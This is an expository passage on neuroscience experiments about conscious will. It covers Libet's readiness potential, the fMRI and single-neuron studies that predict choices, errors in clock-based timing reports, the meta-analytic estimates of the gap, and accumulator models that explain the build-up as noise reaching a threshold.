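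On average, people placed their decision about one second before the movement. But pattern-recognition software could predict which hand they would use, better than chance, from brain activity about seven seconds before the decision. This activity was at the very front of the brain and in the parietal cortex near the midline. Because the fMRI signal lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the predictive activity came up to ten seconds before the decision. In 2013 the same group asked people to choose between adding and subtracting two numbers, and could predict this choice four seconds before the reported decision, so the early activity doesn't have to be preparation to move a particular hand.

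Ten seconds sounds far more damaging to conscious choice than Libet's third of a second. But the predictions in the 2008 experiment were right only about 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. One way to judge the difference is to measure it in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. If a prediction is right with probability p, whichever option the person chooses, it provides

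1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

With p = 0.6, this is

1 − 0.442 − 0.529 = 0.029 bits,

or about 3 per cent of what it would take to know the choice.

The accuracy alone doesn't tell us what the brain had settled by then. The brain might have decided in every trial, with the scanner detecting so little of the relevant activity that the software often got it wrong. Or it might have decided in only one trial in five. If the software got all of those right and guessed in the others, its accuracy would be

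0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 per cent.

Perhaps the brain hadn't yet decided in any trial but always leaned slightly towards one hand, which it would then choose 60 times out of 100. Software that detected the lean would also be right 60 per cent of the time, although each choice was still open.

Such a bias could come from an earlier choice. Suppose someone switches hands in 60 of 100 trials. Anyone who knows which button she pressed last can predict the next one with 60 per cent accuracy, without a scanner. If the last press leaves a trace in her brain activity, software could make the same prediction from that trace.

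A prediction above chance shows that the choice was not independent of earlier brain activity. This rules out the idea that a conscious decision starts from nothing, but few people who think conscious decisions matter hold that view. Even perfect prediction would not show that the conscious decision has no effect. A waiter may correctly predict a regular customer's order every day, though the customer still reads the menu and makes up her mind.

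When the researchers announced the result, they said that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made", according to a press release from idw, a German science news service. They added that they still had to investigate whether a person could reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

### Neurons that change before the reported wish

Recordings from single neurons give much better predictions than brain scans, but less far ahead. In 2011 Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman published recordings from epilepsy patients doing Libet's task. The patients had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find where their seizures began. Many neurons in the middle of the frontal lobe, especially in and around the supplementary motor area, gradually changed their firing rate hundreds or even thousands of milliseconds before W. Few neurons in the medial temporal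 lobe did.

Software that combined the activity of neurons in the supplementary motor area could predict an approaching decision in single trials with more than 80 per cent accuracy, half a second before the moment when patients said they had felt the wish to move. For two equally likely categories, 80 per cent accuracy gives 0.28 bits of information, nearly ten times as much as 60 per cent accuracy. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* adds that when patients chose which hand to move, neurons on the opposite side of the brain increased their firing more than those on the same side. The activity was therefore related to the choice of hand as well as to the timing of the movement.

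In single trials, some neurons changed gradually, while others switched abruptly, at a different moment each time. Averaging turned these abrupt changes into a smooth ramp, and it may do the same to the readiness potential.

Even at 80 per cent accuracy, a decision may follow far fewer than four in five of these changes in the neurons, depending on how often the same change occurs when no decision is coming. The same is true of the readiness potential. Suppose software examines 100 stretches of a recording, 10 of which come just before a decision, and classifies 80 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 8 of those 10 stretches but also 18 of the other 90, so only 8 of the 26 flagged stretches, or 31 per cent, will come before a decision. Fried and his colleagues showed that these neurons usually change before people report a wish, but that doesn't show that the decision is already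 final.

W and the movement are also close together in time, so activity that leads up to one also leads up to the other. A 2022 experiment by Aflalo and colleagues helps separate them. They recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex of people with paralysis, who read on a screen which movement to attempt and then attempted it when they chose. A brain-computer interface could use the neural activity to carry out movements that their muscles no longer could. Triggiani and colleagues report that activity related to the movement started when the instruction appeared and later developed over about a second to trigger the movement. None of the activity marked W, and some movements happened before the person's reported decision to move.

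This suggests that at least one part of the brain can prepare and trigger a movement without indicating when the person becomes aware of wanting it. But awareness might depend on other regions, as Aflalo and colleagues noted. The activity also began with the instruction, when the person knew what she was going to do, which supports Cheron and Cebolla's objection that the intention exists well before the reported wish.

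### Reading a time off a moving clock

To use Libet's clock, a person has to match a brief event to the position of a moving object. Han and colleagues compare this to timing stars through a telescope. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job because the times he recorded for stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match his superior's. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later found that trained observers differ consistently in such judgements.

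They describe a reported time as the sum of three parts:

reported time = time of the event + time taken to become aware of it + reading error.

For a skin pulse or a sound, the experimenter knows when the event happened but can't separate the delay in sensing it from the error in reading the clock. Libet's students placed the skin pulse 47 milliseconds too early on average, so he moved their reported wishes 47 milliseconds later, from −192 to −145 milliseconds. But suppose they took 100 milliseconds to feel the pulse. Their reading error was then −147 milliseconds, because 100 − 147 = −47. Correcting the reported wish for that error would move it from −192 to −45 milliseconds, which would increase Libet's gap but leave hardly any time for a veto. His correction works only if the delay and the reading error add up to the same total for a pulse as for a wish, and nobody knows whether they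 do.

Errors in reading the clock can be large even for simple events. Across studies, the average error in timing a sound ranged from 166 milliseconds too early to 95 milliseconds too late. People often remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, which would make their reports too late, but other errors shift the reports earlier. W also comes closer to the key press if the clock hand moves faster or the dial has very few markings. The clock's speed is more likely to affect how people read the clock than how they make decisions.

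In one experiment that Han and colleagues review, people reported 10 to 15 per cent of their decisions to press a key as coming after the press. These reports cannot be literally true, but the errors could come from misreading the clock rather than from inventing a decision. If every decision came 130 milliseconds before the press, and clock readings had a standard deviation of 111 milliseconds, as they did for sounds, about 12 per cent of the reports would fall after the press.

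The effect of practice is harder to explain this way. Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, describe two studies in which some people reported M, the time of the movement, before moving on to W. These people placed the wish clearly before the movement, as Libet's students had. People who started with W placed the wish and the movement about equally far ahead of the actual movement. Perhaps they had no separate experience of wanting to move and only learned from the instructions that there should be one, or they may have needed practice to tell two similar experiences apart.

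Bredikhin and colleagues also found earlier W times in people who had already reported M. But even people who had not yet reported M distinguished the wish from the movement. They concluded that W may reflect a real intention "at least to some extent". Their result makes it less likely that the order of the tasks created the wish, though it confirms that the order affects when people say the wish occurred.

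W also varies widely between groups of people doing similar tasks. In the studies that Triggiani and colleagues review, healthy volunteers placed the wish 101 milliseconds before the movement in one experiment and 401 milliseconds before it in another. In a third study, people who were hard to hypnotise placed the wish about 100 milliseconds before the movement, and highly hypnotisable people placed it about 20 milliseconds after. The groups may become aware of their intentions at different times, or they may differ in how they interpret the task and read the clock. The reports alone are not enough to tell which.

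### Changing the reported wish after the movement

If people notice a wish to move and remember where the clock hand was, nothing that happens after the movement should affect the time they report (W). But they might instead work backwards from the movement, assuming they must have wanted to move shortly before they did. In that case, changing when the movement seems to happen should change W.

In 2007 Hakwan Lau, Robert Rogers and Richard Passingham used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil outside the head briefly disturbs activity in the cortex beneath it. They stimulated an area just in front of the supplementary motor area, either at the moment of the movement or 200 milliseconds later. Compared with pointing the coil away from the head, stimulation made W 9 milliseconds earlier at the first timing and 16 milliseconds earlier at the second. Stimulation half a second or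 more after the movement had no such effect, and neither did stimulation of the primary motor cortex.

A magnetic pulse can't change a wish that occurred at least 200 milliseconds earlier, so it must have changed the memory of the wish or the process of reporting it. But the effect was only 16 milliseconds, which is less than half the distance between adjacent marks on Libet's dial and far too little to account for the gap between the readiness potential and W. The result also doesn't show that people infer their wishes, because someone could observe a wish accurately before the pulse slightly disturbed their memory of its timing.

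In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham changed the apparent time of the movement instead. People pressed a button that had no click they could feel, and a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later signaled that the press had registered. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press, and nearly all the reported times were after the muscles had started to act. In a second experiment people watched their hand on video delayed by 120 milliseconds, and W was 44 milliseconds later than without the delay.

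The second result gives a rough idea of how much people rely on what they see. If they had worked out W entirely from the video, it should have moved by the full 120 milliseconds, and if they had ignored the video, it should not have moved at all. It moved by

44 ÷ 120 = 37 per cent of the delay.

This looks like a compromise between the video and something else. People could still feel their finger move, so the movement may not have seemed a full 120 milliseconds late. The remaining 63 per cent could therefore come from people observing their wish to move, from feeling the movement, or from both.

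A 2007 experiment by Patrick Haggard and Jonathan Cole is harder to reconcile with the idea that people time their wish by simply counting back from the movement. When pressing a key produces a tone, people tend to judge the press and the tone as closer together in time than they are. Haggard and Cole found this shift in the judged times of the press and the tone, but not in that of the wish. Their result may differ from Banks and Isham's because Banks and Isham's beep marked the press itself, while Haggard and Cole's tone was a consequence of it. People may use evidence about when they acted to time their wish, but ignore what the action caused.

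When Haggard and Cole also tried telling people only afterwards which event to report, people gave about the same time for the wish, the press and the tone. Apparently, people can time these events separately only if they know in advance which one to attend to. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone watches for the moment a wish to move begins, so people may normally have no precise memory of it.

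In 2015 Zachary Douglas and colleagues applied weak electrical stimulation through the scalp to the left primary motor cortex and a region of the parietal cortex. W came 60 to 70 milliseconds earlier, but M did not change. If people calculated W only from the apparent time of the movement, W and M should have shifted together. Douglas and colleagues also found that EEG activity before the movement and activity after it each helped predict W. They concluded that people's experience of intention comes from brain activity over an extended period before and after the movement.

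Direct brain stimulation gives the clearest evidence that people can feel an intention to move without moving. In 2009, surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex of awake patients, who then felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot. With stronger stimulation, the patients believed they had moved, although no muscle had become active. They can't have inferred their desire from a movement. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved but denied it. Such experiments don't show when a desire begins in ordinary action, or how accurately people remember its time.

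People can also be wrong about whether they made a decision. In 2009 Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass had people press buttons quickly in response to pictures. Occasionally the picture changed colour, which meant they could choose whether to go ahead. Afterwards they said whether they had been able to choose or the signal had come too late. Some of the presses they described as chosen were as fast as those in trials where there was nothing to decide. In these cases, people had probably already committed to pressing when the colour changed, and only later described it as a decision.

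In 2016, Adam Bear and Paul Bloom found a similar effect for choices that involved no movement. People saw five white circles and silently picked one before one turned red. They then said whether the red circle was the one they had picked. Since the computer chose the circle at random, the answer should have been yes one time in five. People said yes more often than that when the circle turned red very soon, but not when they had more time. Seeing the red circle probably influenced some choices that people were still making, and they then believed they had made those choices before it turned red.

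This is an example of postdiction, in which later events shape what a person seems to have experienced earlier. It shows that a choice can seem to come before the event that influenced it. But Bear and Bloom's participants did not report a time on a clock, and choosing among circles is different from feeling an urge to move. The effect also appeared only in hurried choices. Together with the experiments on W, this result makes it likely that people partly observe the time of their wish and partly reconstruct it. The balance probably changes with the task, so researchers can't correct W by a fixed amount.

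### What a cold hand can test

The body might also influence the decision before the movement. Some researchers propose that when people have no reason to choose one moment over another, signals from the body help to determine when they act. In one experiment, people pressed a key more often while breathing out. Signals from the hand could have a similar influence.

Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) tested this with cold water in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*. Before blocks of 20 trials, 78 people held one hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds, dried off, and then did Libet's task, always pressing the key with the right hand. They cooled the right hand before some blocks and the left hand before others, so that the researchers could separate the effects of numbness in the active hand from the general effects of cold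 and pain. Before the remaining blocks, they put the right hand in warm water.

| Hand in the water | Mean W before the key press | Mean wait before the key press |
|---|---|---|
| Right, cold | 76 ms | 4,489 ms |
| Left, cold | 67 ms | 4,497 ms |
| Right, warm | 77 ms | 4,500 ms |

Shum and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 0.06 for W, which means that the results were about 17 times as likely if the water's temperature had no effect as if it had one. The time people waited before pressing did not change either.

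Shum and colleagues' result is compatible with Banks and Isham's because the two experiments tested different things. Banks and Isham gave people misleading evidence about when they had pressed the button. Cold water may make a press feel weaker, but there is no reason to think it makes the press seem later. People with a cold hand could still work backwards from the movement and arrive at the same W as people with a warm one. Shum and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a large influence of feeling in the hand on the decision, but it provides little evidence about whether people infer W afterwards.

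Even the narrower conclusion depends on how numb the hands were. Shum and colleagues chose fairly mild cold because stronger treatment hurt too much, and its effect may have worn off during a block. Numbness might also have slowed people down while pain sped them up. But no hidden effect appeared when people were divided by reported pain or when the first half of each block was compared with the second.

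A muscle becomes active about 60 milliseconds before the key registers a press, so a wish to move 77 milliseconds before the press comes only about 17 milliseconds before muscle onset. If these W times are accurate, most of these people became aware of wanting to move too late for the veto Libet proposed. But they also timed their wishes with the clock, which people can misread, so the result is as much a reason to doubt W as to doubt the veto.

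### How firm the gap is

Braun and colleagues searched for every experiment that had measured at least one of Libet's two reported times in healthy people who chose when to move. They found 43 studies with 804 participants. To make the studies comparable, they expressed all times relative to the start of muscle activity, which they usually estimated by subtracting 60 milliseconds from the time of a button press. Negative values in the table mean the event in the first column came before the one it is compared with.

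| Interval | Pooled mean (ms) | 95% confidence interval (ms) | Expected range for a new study (ms) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain onset compared with W | −479 | −614 to −344 | −842 to −116 | 6 |
| Brain onset compared with muscle onset | −698 | −987 to −409 | −1,474 to 79 | 6 |
| W compared with muscle onset | −122 | −156 to −89 | −257 to 12 | 33 |
| M compared with muscle onset | 13 | 1 to 24 | −31 to 56 | 33 |
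| W compared with M | −134 | −156 to −111 | −214 to −53 | 23 |

The pooled gap is larger than Libet's, and the expected range for a new study does not include zero. But the estimate comes from just six studies, including Libet's own, with 53 participants in total. Six more studies had recorded both brain activity and reported times but did not give an onset for the brain activity. Braun and colleagues asked for the onsets or the raw data but received neither. There were also signs that studies with smaller gaps were missing from the literature. One method of correcting for this reduced the estimate but still left a clear gap of 422 milliseconds.

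The rows of the table don't add up exactly, because they draw on different sets of studies. The difference between −698 and −122 is 576 milliseconds, for example, not 479. The brain onset is also much less certain than W. Some studies used the readiness potential and others the LRP, and they located the onset in different ways. In one study that used the LRP, the reported wish came before the brain onset.

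Only one group, Tomáš Dominik and colleagues, had repeated the whole of Libet's experiment, including the skin pulses. In their replication, published in 2018, people reported their wishes 105 milliseconds later than Libet's students had, and the skin pulses 193 milliseconds later. Since Libet's students had placed the pulses 47 milliseconds too early, the new participants placed them about 146 milliseconds too late. Libet's correction would therefore make their wishes earlier and reduce the gap between the readiness potential and the wish, whereas it had increased the gap in his own data. Dominik and colleagues thought the difference might come from a lack of training with the skin pulses. If so, the correction depends on how much practice people have had.

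The method used to find the onset of the readiness potential can even change whether it comes before or after the intention. *Lost in time* (2015) reports a new experiment on Libet's model in which one method put one participant's intention first. It argues that claims about cause can't rest on averages, and that the order has to hold in every individual. This is reasonable if the claim is that the brain always starts first. But a reversal that appears with only one method, as in two of Libet's own sessions, may be a measurement error.

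*Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* reports results for each of 12 people. The readiness potential came before W in all of them, by about 1.5 seconds on average, roughly three times the pooled estimate. Software placed its onset between 0.59 and 2.94 seconds before the movement. The researchers judged the LRP by eye and found an onset for only eight people. It came before W in seven of them and 55 milliseconds after W in one. Another person's LRP seemed to begin before the readiness potential, although the LRP is supposed to reflect the later part of the build-up. Measurements of a single person's brain activity are evidently not precise enough to settle the order when the gap is small.

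The clock may also make the readiness potential seem to start too early. In 2011 Jeff Miller and colleagues found that the signal was larger when people had to watch a clock than when they did not. A larger signal rises above the noise sooner, so it appears to start earlier. Triggiani and colleagues conclude that the true gap between the start of the readiness potential and awareness could be smaller than Libet thought, or might not exist. Some gap seems likely, since Kornhuber and Deecke recorded readiness potentials lasting up to a second and a half without a clock. But nobody can say when people become aware of wanting to move if they aren't asked to watch for it.

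In nearly all of these experiments, the averaged brain signal began before the reported wish, but estimates of the gap range from less than a tenth of a second to a second and a half. Much of that variation comes from the choice of signal and the definition of its onset. Testing more participants would make the average for any one definition more precise, but would not show which definition, if any, marks the start of a decision.

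## The readiness potential reinterpreted as accumulated noise, from 2010

Libet's argument requires the early readiness potential to be the start of one particular movement. From 2010, researchers tested this by recording decisions that led to no movement and by working out whether random brain activity could produce the same average curve.

### Deciding to move and deciding not to

In *Brain preparation before a voluntary action*, Trevena and Miller (2010) had people wait for a tone that came at an unpredictable moment, then decide whether to tap a key at once or do nothing. They told people to tap about half the time. A slow negative drift in the EEG preceded the tone. If the drift were preparation for a movement, it should have been stronger when people went on to tap. Trevena and Miller found no sign of this, and concluded that Libet's results do not show that the brain starts voluntary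 movements unconsciously.

Gomes (2010), in *Preparing to move and deciding not to move*, doubted that the experiment had recorded Libet's signal. The recorded drift barely reached 2 millionths of a volt and grew in a straight line for more than two and a half seconds, whereas Libet's readiness potential could reach 10 millionths of a volt and stood out clearly from the EEG before it. Gomes thought the drift was a contingent negative variation, a slow wave that appears when people are warned that they will soon have to respond to a signal. Here, the warning was the appearance of a clock on the screen. The two waves look alike, and Schurger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had settled whether they are distinct.

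Gomes's stronger objection is that the tone fixed the time of the decision. The participants chose whether to move, whereas Libet's students chose when, so the experiment doesn't directly show what the brain does before a self-timed movement.

A larger wave, more like Libet's, followed the tone, and at the top of the head it was very similar whether or not people tapped. Gomes suggested that people who were ready either to tap or not to tap began to prepare the tap automatically, and sometimes held it back. On this interpretation, the wave reflects preparation, but the same preparation can end in no movement, so no one could tell from the wave alone what the person had decided.

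### A noisy signal and a threshold

In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed an explanation for the build-up. They started from a standard model of how people make decisions about what they see. In this model, someone who has to say which way a cloud of dots is drifting collects evidence from moment to moment and responds when the total reaches a threshold. Libet's task provides no evidence to collect, because nothing makes one moment better for moving than another. They proposed that the brain uses the same mechanism anyway, and that its random activity determines when the total reaches the threshold.

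In their model, a signal x starts each trial at zero. At every small time step it changes by

Δx = (I − kx) Δt + c √Δt ξ,

where Δt is the length of the step and ξ is a new random number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant I is a steady push towards moving. People know that they have to move in every trial and should not wait forever, and the push stands for this pressure. The term kx is a leak, which pulls the signal down more strongly the higher it gets. The constant c sets the size of the noise. A movement follows when x first reaches the threshold.

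The best-fitting values were I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298, with c fixed at 0.1. Suppose the signal is at 0.25 and the step lasts a thousandth of a second. The push and the leak together change it by

(0.11 − 0.5 × 0.25) × 0.001 = −0.000015,

while the noise typically changes it by 0.1 × √0.001 = 0.003 in either direction, about 200 times as much. Over longer periods the difference shrinks, because steady changes add up in proportion to time and random ones only in proportion to its square root. If the pull stayed the same for a full second, it would amount to −0.015, against typical noise of 0.1.

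Three quantities describe how the signal behaves once it has settled:

- The push and the leak balance where I = kx, so the signal hovers around I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22.
- Noise keeps spreading the signal out and the leak keeps drawing it back. They balance at a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1/√1 = 0.1.
- A displacement from 0.22 shrinks by a factor of e^(−kt) in t seconds, so it takes 1/k = 2 seconds to fall to 37 per cent of its size. This is the signal's memory.

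The threshold is 0.078 above the signal's average level, or about 0.8 standard deviations, so the signal can reach it without an unusual burst of activity. If the signal weren't stopped at the threshold, it would be above that level about 22 per cent of the time.

### Looking back from the threshold

Because the signal has a memory of about two seconds, it is unlikely to have been at its average level just before it reached 0.298. It was probably already somewhat high. A settled signal of this kind looks statistically the same played backwards as forwards, so the formula for how a displacement fades also describes how it typically arose. At t seconds before the signal is at the threshold, its expected level is roughly

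0.22 + 0.078 × e^(−0.5t).

| Time before the threshold | Expected level of the signal |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.226 |
| 3 s | 0.237 |
| 2 s | 0.249 |
| 1 s | 0.267 |
| 0.5 s | 0.281 |
| 0 s | 0.298 |

This average is a slow curve that steepens towards the movement, and it looks much like the readiness potential when turned upside down to match the negative EEG drift. No event two seconds or one second before the movement started the curve. It appears because the average includes only stretches that end at the threshold, and back-averaging always selects data in this way. Share prices can show the same effect. If an analyst takes many shares whose prices wander at random, finds the day each first reached 100, and averages the prices from the weeks before, the average will climb towards 100.

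The formula is an approximation. It covers every moment at which the signal is at the threshold of 0.298, including moments when it has just come down from a higher level. A movement follows only the first crossing, so the signal must have been below the threshold until then, which lowers its average in the preceding seconds and makes the final climb steeper. The signal also starts each trial at zero and may reach the threshold before it has settled around 0.22.

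In 1983, Libet replied to the idea of a threshold by arguing that something must still bias the random activity when the average begins to rise. The model undermines this reply, because its average rises even though the push is constant and the noise favours neither direction.

### Waiting times and the shape of the curve

In the 2012 study, sixteen people did Libet's task, pressing a button with the thumb. The spot on the clock took three seconds to go round, and participants had to let it complete one turn before pressing. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene left out of the analysis the EEG data from the two participants who showed no readiness potential.

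To avoid tailoring the model to the EEG, they chose the push, the leak and the threshold only by how well the model reproduced the time people waited before pressing. They then ran the model with those values, averaged the simulated signals before each threshold crossing, and compared the result with the readiness potential of the other 14 people. From 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the press, the simulated curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the real one (r² = 0.96). Slightly different values fitted the EEG less well.

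The waiting times also varied more in people who waited longer on average, as the model predicts and as is true of reaction times. The model does not account for some other features of the data. For example, long waits tended to follow other long waits, and people slightly preferred to press while the spot was in the lower half of the clock.

The model also helps explain an older finding that neural activity in crayfish builds up for one to two seconds before they start walking, about as long as it does in humans before a movement. Slowly varying noise is common to many nervous systems, so averaging backwards from a movement should give similar curves in both species. If the build-up were a sign of planning, it would be odd for people and crayfish to need the same time for it.

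A close fit to one smooth curve is fairly weak evidence for the model, because many mechanisms could produce a gradual rise. Stronger evidence required a prediction that does not follow from the usual interpretation of the readiness potential.

### Interrupting the wait with a click

If the signal fluctuates all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the person is not about to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene tested this in 13 of the participants, who did another 150 trials of the same task. This time they might hear a click at a random moment, and then they had to press the button as fast as they could. If they pressed of their own accord first, the trial ended without a click.

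In the model, the click makes the signal rise steeply from whatever level it has reached. If the click raises the signal by 1 unit per second, the signal reaches the threshold in 18 milliseconds from a level of 0.28 and in 148 milliseconds from 0.15. Fast responses should therefore tend to come when the signal was already high, and because the signal's level depends on its earlier levels, it should have been high for some time before the click.

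The EEG confirmed this. In the half second before the click, the signal was more negative for the fastest third of each person's responses than for the slowest third. The click's timing was unpredictable, so nobody could have been preparing to respond to it.

People might have been about to press anyway. They were told to say "coincidence" when this happened, and Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene excluded those trials, which made up 4 per cent of the total. People might also have become readier to move as the trial went on, which would make late responses faster and the late EEG more negative. But fast and slow responses were spread equally over the trial.

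A possibility that is harder to exclude is that the brain unconsciously begins to prepare a movement several times in each trial and usually stops. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene replied that this is essentially their own proposal. That is fair as far as Libet's argument goes, since preparation that usually leads to no movement is not a decision. But it also means that the experiment can't show whether the fluctuations are truly aimless.

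The experiment recorded moments when people could have moved of their own accord but did not, which back-averaging leaves out. It shows that drifts resembling the readiness potential occur at such moments and affect how fast people can respond. It doesn't show that the readiness potential consists of these drifts, and Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene wrote that their study shows this is possible but does not prove it.

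### When the decision happens

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed calling only the threshold crossing a decision, because activity below the threshold could just as well have faded away. They placed the crossing about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Around that time, the build-up becomes stronger over one side of the head, and the motor cortex abruptly becomes more excitable. In their experiment, people reported that the wish to move (W) came, on average, 152 milliseconds before the press.

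On this account, people report no wish to move when the readiness potential starts because the brain has not yet decided to move. The interval between that start and W, the reported time of the wish, is still several hundred milliseconds, but it is no longer interpreted as a delay between a decision and awareness of it.

The agreement between 150 and 152 milliseconds is less exact than it looks. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene chose 150 milliseconds before fitting the model, and the model fitted slightly better with a crossing at 100 milliseconds. Clock readings of a single event can also vary by more than 100 milliseconds. So the decision could easily come a little before or after awareness.

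Libet's experiment seemed to show that awareness follows the first commitment to act, which must be true if consciousness corrects decisions already made. If the commitment comes only when the signal crosses the threshold, the experiment no longer shows this. The model also does not show that the conscious wish causes the movement. The noise that carries the signal over the threshold is unconscious, and the equation has no term for awareness. The wish could help cause the crossing, result from it, or share its causes.

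### Noise as the input

The 2012 model uses white noise, in which each random number is independent of the last. But in the brain's electrical activity, slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, so the level at one moment partly predicts the level a little later. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) put noise of this kind into the model and reanalysed the earlier recordings. He also asked whether the EEG reflects the accumulated total, as the 2012 model assumed, or the noise that goes into it.

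Filling two baths illustrates how to tell whether the EEG reflects the input or the total. The flow from the tap is the input and the water level is the total. Both baths hold 100 litres, but one fills at 20 litres a minute and the other at 10. Two minutes before each is full, the first contains 60 litres and the second 80, so the faster bath has the stronger flow but the lower level. A short wait corresponds to the faster bath. The early part of the EEG should therefore be stronger after short waits if it reflects the input, and weaker if it reflects the total.

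From 1.5 to 0.5 seconds before the press, the readiness potential was stronger after short waits, which supports the view that the electrodes pick up the input rather than the total. If so, the formula for looking back from the threshold, which applies to the total, doesn't describe the recorded signal. But the same selection still applies, because runs of noise that push the total upwards are more likely to come before a crossing.

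Schurger also tried to include W in the model. He added a second threshold slightly below the first, and crossing it serves as a warning that a movement is imminent. He assumed that the time between the two crossings influences when people later say they felt the wish to move. A slowly rising signal takes longer to get from one threshold to the other, so people should report an earlier wish after long waits. This happened in 13 of 14 cases, but the effect was small. W came about 12 milliseconds earlier for each extra second of waiting, and the correlation of −0.12 means that waiting time explained little more than 1 per cent of the variation. Schurger did not claim that the warning alone determines W, since events after a movement can also shift W.

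Schmidt and colleagues explain the readiness potential without an accumulator. According to *Differences in Intersubject Early Readiness Potentials Between Voluntary and Instructed Actions*, they attribute it to selective sampling of slow cortical potentials, which are slow waves in the EEG that continue whether or not anyone moves. If people are somewhat more likely to start moving while a wave is going negative, the average EEG before their movements will be negative too.

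### Less variable activity before people act

In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found signs that something special happens before a self-initiated movement. This would not be necessary if the readiness potential came only from a constant push and constant noise.

Participants watched randomly moving dots and waited for them to start moving together to the left or right. A correct answer earned two pence. The wait could last up to a minute and the session lasted an hour, so participants could save time by pressing both keys to skip a trial, which earned one penny. In other blocks, they skipped only when a cross on the screen turned red. The researchers timed the red crosses to match each person's earlier skips, so the two kinds of skip differed mainly in whether participants chose when to skip.

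Khalighinejad and colleagues measured how much the EEG varied from trial to trial. This variability fell more before self-initiated skips than before cued ones. Any accumulator model produces some fall, because every trial ends at the same threshold. But to reproduce the size of the fall they observed, the researchers had to let the model's noise, c, decrease as the movement approached.

A fall in noise is a consistent change before action, so it supports part of the older idea that the brain prepares to act. It doesn't imply an early decision, because the remaining noise can still determine when the signal reaches the threshold. The skips also differed from the wrist movements in Libet's experiment, since people had a reason to give up on a trial that was taking too long. The drop in noise might come from that judgement about time and money.

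### Whether the moment is fixed from the start

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, pointed out that researchers had never measured the fluctuations on which the model depends, but had inferred them from averages. To show how little can be concluded from these averages, Bogler and colleagues fitted a model with no noise during the trial.

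In this linear ballistic accumulator, the signal starts at a random level and rises in a straight line at a random rate, both set when the trial begins. With a threshold of 0.3 and a start at zero, a rate of 0.06 per second produces a movement after 5 seconds, and a rate of 0.03 produces one after 10. Although the time of movement is fixed from the outset, the model still gives a realistic spread of waiting times and fits the readiness potential well. The shape of the measured curve doesn't rule the model out, because some studies find that the build-up steepens and others find that it is nearly straight.

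The linear model also predicts the result with the clicks, since a signal that is already high when the click comes needs to rise less to trigger a response. Fast responses were no more common late in the trial, but this may not count against the model. A signal that only climbs should be higher by then, but trials that last long enough for a late click are mostly ones with a slow rise, so the difference could be small.

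Bogler and colleagues therefore consider the early-decision and late-decision accounts equally plausible until someone measures the fluctuations. The readiness potential follows the brain's decision on the early account and precedes it on the late account, where the decision comes only at the threshold.

Recordings from rats illustrate the difficulty. In a 2014 experiment by Murakami and colleagues, rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Some neurons in a motor area of the brain increased their firing up to a fixed level just before a rat gave up, and others fired at rates related to how long it would wait. Schurger interpreted the first group as the output of an accumulator and the second as its input. Bogler and colleagues noticed that the second group mostly carried information about waiting time briefly, around the start of the trial or even before it. If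 a rat's patience is already set at that point, the linear model fits better.

### What the push does and what the noise does

Bogler and colleagues also objected that accounts of the 2012 model had overstated the role of the noise. With the published values, the push adds an average of 0.7 units before a crossing, more than twice the threshold, and the leak removes the excess. The noise adds zero on average.

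That comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Upward and downward steps are equally likely, so the noise should average about zero even if it alone determined when people moved. Removing each part in turn is more informative. Without noise, the signal levels off at 0.22 and never reaches the threshold of 0.298. Without the push, the signal fluctuates around zero and the threshold is three standard deviations away, so people would wait far too long. The push explains why people move within seconds, but it is the same in every trial, so it can't explain why someone moves after four seconds in one trial and nine in the next. Only the noise can explain that difference in this model, as Bogler and colleagues accept.

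Their criticism does correct a common description of the model, in which the push first brings the signal near the threshold and noise then carries it across. In their simulations, 52.7 per cent of movements came within the first 5 seconds, before the signal had fully settled. With the values from Schurger's 2018 version, the push alone would carry the signal past the threshold of 0.1256 in about 2.3 seconds, and eventually to 0.1/0.6 = 0.167.

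Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene gave an everyday example of the same division. Someone reading a newspaper puts a cup of coffee within reach, meaning to drink it. She will take a sip sooner or later, and a fluctuation may determine whether she reaches for the cup now or half a second from now. Her conscious intention to drink came before that fluctuation. In Libet's experiment, the students' agreement to do the task plays the same role as her intention. In *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will*, Brass, Furstenberg and Mele describe such agreements as conditional intentions. People form them at the start, and they configure the process that later triggers the movement. Brass, Furstenberg and Mele add that the early brain activity reflects the process of deciding, not its outcome.

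"Noise" in these models means only variation that the researchers haven't explained. It could be fundamentally random, or it could come from thoughts about whether one has waited long enough, attempts to seem unpredictable, or other unrecorded causes. Some of these causes might be conscious. Bogler and colleagues therefore doubt that calling the input random is enough to show that the brain has not yet decided.

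### From equations to neurons

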